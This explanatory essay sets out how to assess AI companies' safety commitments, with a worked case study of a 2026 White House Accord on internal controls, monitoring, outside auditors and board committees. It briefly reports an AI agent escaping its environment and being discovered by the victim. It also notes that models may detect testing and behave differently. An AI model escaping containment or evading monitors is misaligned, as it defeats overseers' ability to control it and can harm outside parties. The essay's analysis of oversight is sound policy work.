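Research on financial disclosure suggests that legal liability can make companies disclose either less or more. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies sued over their disclosures provided less information afterwards. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that technology companies published more forecasts after Congress gave forward-looking statements extra legal protection in 1995. But Skinner (1994) found that companies often announced bad earnings news early, probably in part because investors could sue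 them for hiding it. Liability seems to discourage optimistic predictions and encourage prompt disclosure of bad news. For AI safety, that might mean fewer promises but more incident reports, a tradeoff with some benefit.

AI companies show some signs of caution. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it described the goals in its new safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". Separating the documents makes it harder to argue that breaking the voluntary policy breaks the law, although SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still cover what Anthropic says in that policy.

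Anthropic gave other reasons for its changes, mainly competition, though the timing fits. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had also loosened their promises in February and April 2025, months before Newsom signed SB 53, so companies were evidently willing to promise less without this law.

SB 53 prevents a large developer from avoiding liability by publishing nothing, but it doesn't prevent vague wording. A legislature could reduce vagueness by specifying what a framework must contain, such as who monitors tests and how quickly they must respond to an alert. In the meantime, a company can negotiate binding terms with the state. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions that included a promise that "safety will be prioritized". If the agreed text is no more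 specific than that, it would be very hard to enforce.

Lawsuits could also discourage honest warnings. In November 2026 four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs say these warnings are right, and use them to show that the companies knew the danger and carried on, not that they lied about the risk. The plaintiffs would have had much less to quote if the companies had built the same models but kept quiet about the risks.

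## How can a reader assess a new safety commitment?

A reader can reach a rough judgement of a new commitment in an afternoon, using seven questions to work out what the company has promised and one of five verdicts to record what it has done since. It's best to start from the company's own text, because news reports tend to drop the qualifying words, and to save a dated copy.

### Seven questions

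1. Whom does the promise bind, the company or only the executive speaking? A post on an executive's social media account is weaker than a page on the company's website or a signature on the company's behalf.
2. What act does the company promise? A stranger should be able to recognise the act. "Publish a safety framework" passes this test and "recognise the importance of testing" doesn't.
3. By what date, or after what trigger? If there is a trigger, it matters who decides that it has happened. Anthropic, for example, judges for itself whether it has a significant lead over its rivals.
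4. What evidence would show that the company did it? It helps to write down the answer before searching, because otherwise almost anything the company has published can start to look like evidence.
5. Who checks, and may they publish what they find?
6. Who can change the promise, and with what notice?
7. What does breaking it cost? The cost might be a fine, a breach of contract or a bad week in the press. A promise that would be expensive to break is a costly signal.

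The fourth question comes from a line of work that began with *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and several dozen colleagues. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough for outside evidence to support or refute. They looked for ways to supply that evidence through institutions (such as audits and bounties), software (such as records of how a developer built a system) and hardware. Among other things, they recommended that a laboratory measure the computing power used for a single project in great detail and report how it did so. If OpenAI had used such a method for its superalignment team, outsiders could have checked the 20% promise.

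### Five verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Evidence shows the whole act, on time | Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro at launch |
| Partly kept | Evidence shows part of the act, or all of it late | xAI finished its safety framework three months late |
| Not shown | The promise has fallen due, but the company could have kept it without leaving public evidence | Most of the 2023 promises to protect model weights |
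| Broken | Evidence shows that the company didn't act, or acted against its promise | Mistral had no safety framework by June 2026, over a year after its deadline |
| Not yet due | The date or trigger hasn't arrived | Meta's promise to stop developing a "critical" model, as long as it has no such model |

A reader can rate a commitment "kept" or "partly kept" before its deadline if the company acts early, but inaction alone doesn't make it "broken" before then. If the company set no deadline, the reader can choose a reasonable one and say that they chose it.

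The hardest choice is usually between "broken" and "not shown", because both often start from a search that found nothing. What that silence means depends on how likely the search was to find something if the company had acted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that a company kept a promise before anyone looks. If it promised to publish a document, a search would find an existing document perhaps 95% of the time, so finding nothing lowers the chance to

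0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4) ≈ 7%

If it promised an insider-threat programme, and only a quarter of the companies that have one disclose it, the same empty search leaves the chance at

0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4) ≈ 53%

After a second careful search, the missing document justifies "broken". The missing programme is only "not shown".

Publishing a policy fulfills a promise to publish one, but it doesn't show that the company follows the policy. If the company promised to follow it, a reader needs evidence that the company has done so, such as test results, a release that the company held back, or an account from an outsider who has read the internal records.

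Each verdict needs a date, since new evidence can change it. On 11 May 2025, the day after xAI's deadline, the right verdict on its safety framework was "broken". On 20 August it became "partly kept". A useful entry gives the exact wording of the promise, the verdict, the newest evidence and its date, and the date of the next review. It should also include the source of the evidence, because a company's own blog post deserves less weight than a report from an evaluator who was free to disagree.

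### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a single page headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord and the deadlines the White House announced on 3 December make a good test case for the seven questions.

| Question | Text of 29 September | What the December statement added |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Six companies | — |
| What act? | Four layers of controls and audits; regular meetings on standards | Smaller first steps within the four layers |
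| By when? | No date | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| What evidence? | None specified | A public announcement about internal controls |
| Who checks? | An auditor or evaluator that each company picks, with no stated right to publish | A review by a committee of each company's own board |
| Who can change it? | Not stated | — |
| What does breaking it cost? | No legal penalty | — |

The executives signed for their companies, but it is less clear which legal entities they meant. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists Sundar Pichai as signing for Alphabet, while IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* calls him Google's chief executive. Musk's company appears as SpaceXAI, xAI or, in CNA's report on the December meeting, SpaceX. The distinction could matter for the promise about boards because a parent company and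 its subsidiary can have different directors.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the White House that day but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Tom's Hardware notes that no law or regulator enforces it. Deception law could still apply if a company falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, because that claim can be checked.

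The company leaders also helped set their own deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that they agreed on the dates with the chairs of the administration's task force. The same people could presumably agree to postpone them.

A planned federal report might show who has complied with the Accord, but it may not have to cover the Accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it only as a report on AI's risks and opportunities, which a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, will produce within 120 days. Counting from the body's announcement on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February 2027, the day after the second deadline.

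### The Accord's four parts

#### Internal controls

Each company promised "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls should also ensure the models don't hack or enter other systems "in unintended ways". The companies must announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January.

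Announcing a process and putting controls in place need separate verdicts. A company that has announced a process by 1 January will have kept its promise to announce one, but its controls may still be "not shown".

It is also unclear what would count as breaking this part of the commitment. Read literally, "ensure" is a guarantee, so a single escaped agent would be a breach. A fairer reading is that the company promised working controls, and an escape is evidence about whether they work. The company has a decent defence if its monitoring caught the agent within minutes, but not if it first heard about the escape from the victim, as OpenAI did in July.

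In the December statement, the White House replaced "unintended" with "unexpected". A company that expects its agents to escape occasionally could use the new wording as an excuse, though probably nobody intended that.

#### An internal team that checks them

The second promise is to "empower an internal team" that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. In December this became an agreement to "form" a team by the end of the month. All six companies surely employ people who work on safety or security, so any of them could meet the deadline by renaming an existing group. Better evidence would be who leads the team, whom that person reports to, and whether the team can stop a training run. The 2023 promise about trust and safety teams also used the word "empower", and Wang and colleagues had trouble scoring that promise.

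#### An outside auditor or evaluator

The Accord's third part calls for an outsider to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), to which four of the six signatories belong, calls a similar review a confirmatory assessment. In this review, an outsider examines how a developer carried out its own assessments and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the outsider applies independent methods.

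Most outside testing before the Accord examined models. OpenAI has let outsiders evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had helped check its o3 model for major risks. Such a test can show that a model can break into a network, but not whether the company would notice if the model did so during training. Older testing agreements therefore shouldn't count towards this part without more evidence.

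OpenAI's November agreements come closer. OpenAI wrote that the agreements "support our commitments under the White House Accord", as quoted in ITPro. METR's planned test of OpenAI's monitoring best matches the Accord's wording, but it is also the one OpenAI had agreed to only preliminarily. OpenAI has found its evaluators, but they haven't yet reported whether its controls work, so "partly kept" seems right. Anthropic gets the same verdict for METR's team.

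The White House's December wording is looser, requiring each company only to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Both companies could claim to have done this already. Transluce might not count as "hired" because it takes no payment from OpenAI, even though refusing payment makes it more independent.

#### An independent board committee

The committee should oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal and outside checkers, and make sure someone fixes the problems they find. The companies say only that they "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January, so missing that date will be hard to call a broken commitment. But a company that never names a committee will have failed to do what it agreed to in September.

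Several companies already have a board committee that could oversee AI controls. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee predates the Accord and will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. American stock exchanges require listed companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia to have an audit committee of independent directors, which each board could put in charge of AI controls with a single vote. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is less suitable because it elects directors but isn't a board committee.

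### Verdicts as of 4 December 2026

| Company | Internal controls | Internal team | Outside auditor | Board committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Anthropic | Not yet due | Not yet due | Partly kept: METR has worked there since October | Not yet due |
| Meta | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| OpenAI | Not yet due | Not yet due | Partly kept: four assessors under agreement since 16 November | Not yet due |
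| SpaceXAI (xAI) | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Nvidia | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due |

"Not yet due" leaves open whether a company has started work, since any of the six may have a team at work or an auditor under contract that it hasn't announced. Readers can check again on 1 January and 1 February 2027.

The Accord probably caused neither of the two early results. Both companies had already pledged before the signing to take in outside evaluators. OpenAI was finalizing contracts by early October, so its negotiations with four organisations probably began before 29 September. ITPro concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, but "support our commitments" is a much weaker statement. The Accord may have made it harder for OpenAI to drop the plan.

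The Accord's effect should be easier to see at companies that hadn't made the September pledge. If Nvidia hires its first outside evaluator of safety controls in December, or Meta's board adds AI controls to a committee's duties in January, the Accord will be the most likely reason. To judge this, a reader needs to know what each company already had in place on 28 September. The companies could help by marking which of their controls, teams and committees are new.

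### Rewriting a vague clause

The promise to "empower an internal team" could become something that outsiders can test. One version, for a company that trains AI agents, might read:

> By 31 March 2027, the company will name a control-testing team that reports to the board committee and not to the heads of research or product. Every quarter, the team will stage at least 100 forbidden actions, such as an agent trying to leave its test environment, and count how many the monitoring catches. Within 30 days, the company will publish the count, the typical response time and a list of faults still unfixed after 60 days. An outside evaluator will choose half of the staged actions, read the full test records and state publicly whether the company's figures are correct. The company will give 60 days' notice of any change to this promise.

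This has an act, dates, public evidence and a checker who can contradict the company. The number 100 matters because a small test is too easy to pass. Suppose the monitoring misses 3% of forbidden actions. The chance that it catches every one of 20 staged actions is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

but with 100 staged actions it falls to

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The evaluator chooses half of the staged actions so that the company can't fill the test with easy cases. Even so, staged actions may be easier to catch than real ones, particularly if the model can detect that it is being tested.

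A catch rate reveals little about how the monitoring works, so publishing it should not help attackers much, even if a company objects that it would. Publishing the list of unfixed faults would need some care. A company could also fairly object that one rule can't suit both OpenAI and Nvidia, and Wang and colleagues similarly recommended tailoring commitments to each company.

Ignoring the rewritten clause still carries no penalty. A company could change that by including the clause in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, since it would then risk a fine.

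#### What the outside checker would do

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Aidan Homewood and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider can assess whether a company is following its own safety framework. The company has to decide who does the review and when, what the reviewer may see, how to assess compliance, how much to publish, and what happens to a model if the findings are bad. For each choice, the paper sets out options from minimal to comprehensive. Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but warn that they cost money, can leak sensitive information and may damage a company's reputation.

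*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which Brundage wrote with another large group of researchers, proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The Accord doesn't specify a level, so a company that hires an auditor for two weeks and one that gives an auditor permanent access could both be rated "kept". If companies had to name the level, readers could at least tell these cases apart.

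### Limits of the procedure

A reader can use this procedure to check whether a company kept its promise, but not whether keeping it makes AI safer. A company could stage its 100 actions every quarter, publish excellent results and still train a model that nobody can control. To judge whether the promised act improves safety, a reader needs technical evidence, such as how often similar monitoring has caught real incidents.

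Verdicts also depend on how the reader divides up a promise. Splitting the outside-auditor part into two promises, one to sign up an evaluator and one to have the assessment done, would change OpenAI's verdict from "partly kept" to "kept" for the first and "not yet due" for the second. Two people can reduce this problem by agreeing on the parts first, then judging them separately, much as Wang and colleagues' scorers did.

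The procedure can also favor companies that promise little. A company that keeps seven of ten demanding promises scores 70%, while one that makes a single easy promise and keeps it scores 100%. Microsoft can't get a bad verdict on the Accord because it didn't sign. A percentage alone is therefore a poor way to compare companies. A better way is to list the same possible promises for every company, such as outside testing before release or a published incident report within 15 days, and to write "no promise" wherever a company hasn't made one.
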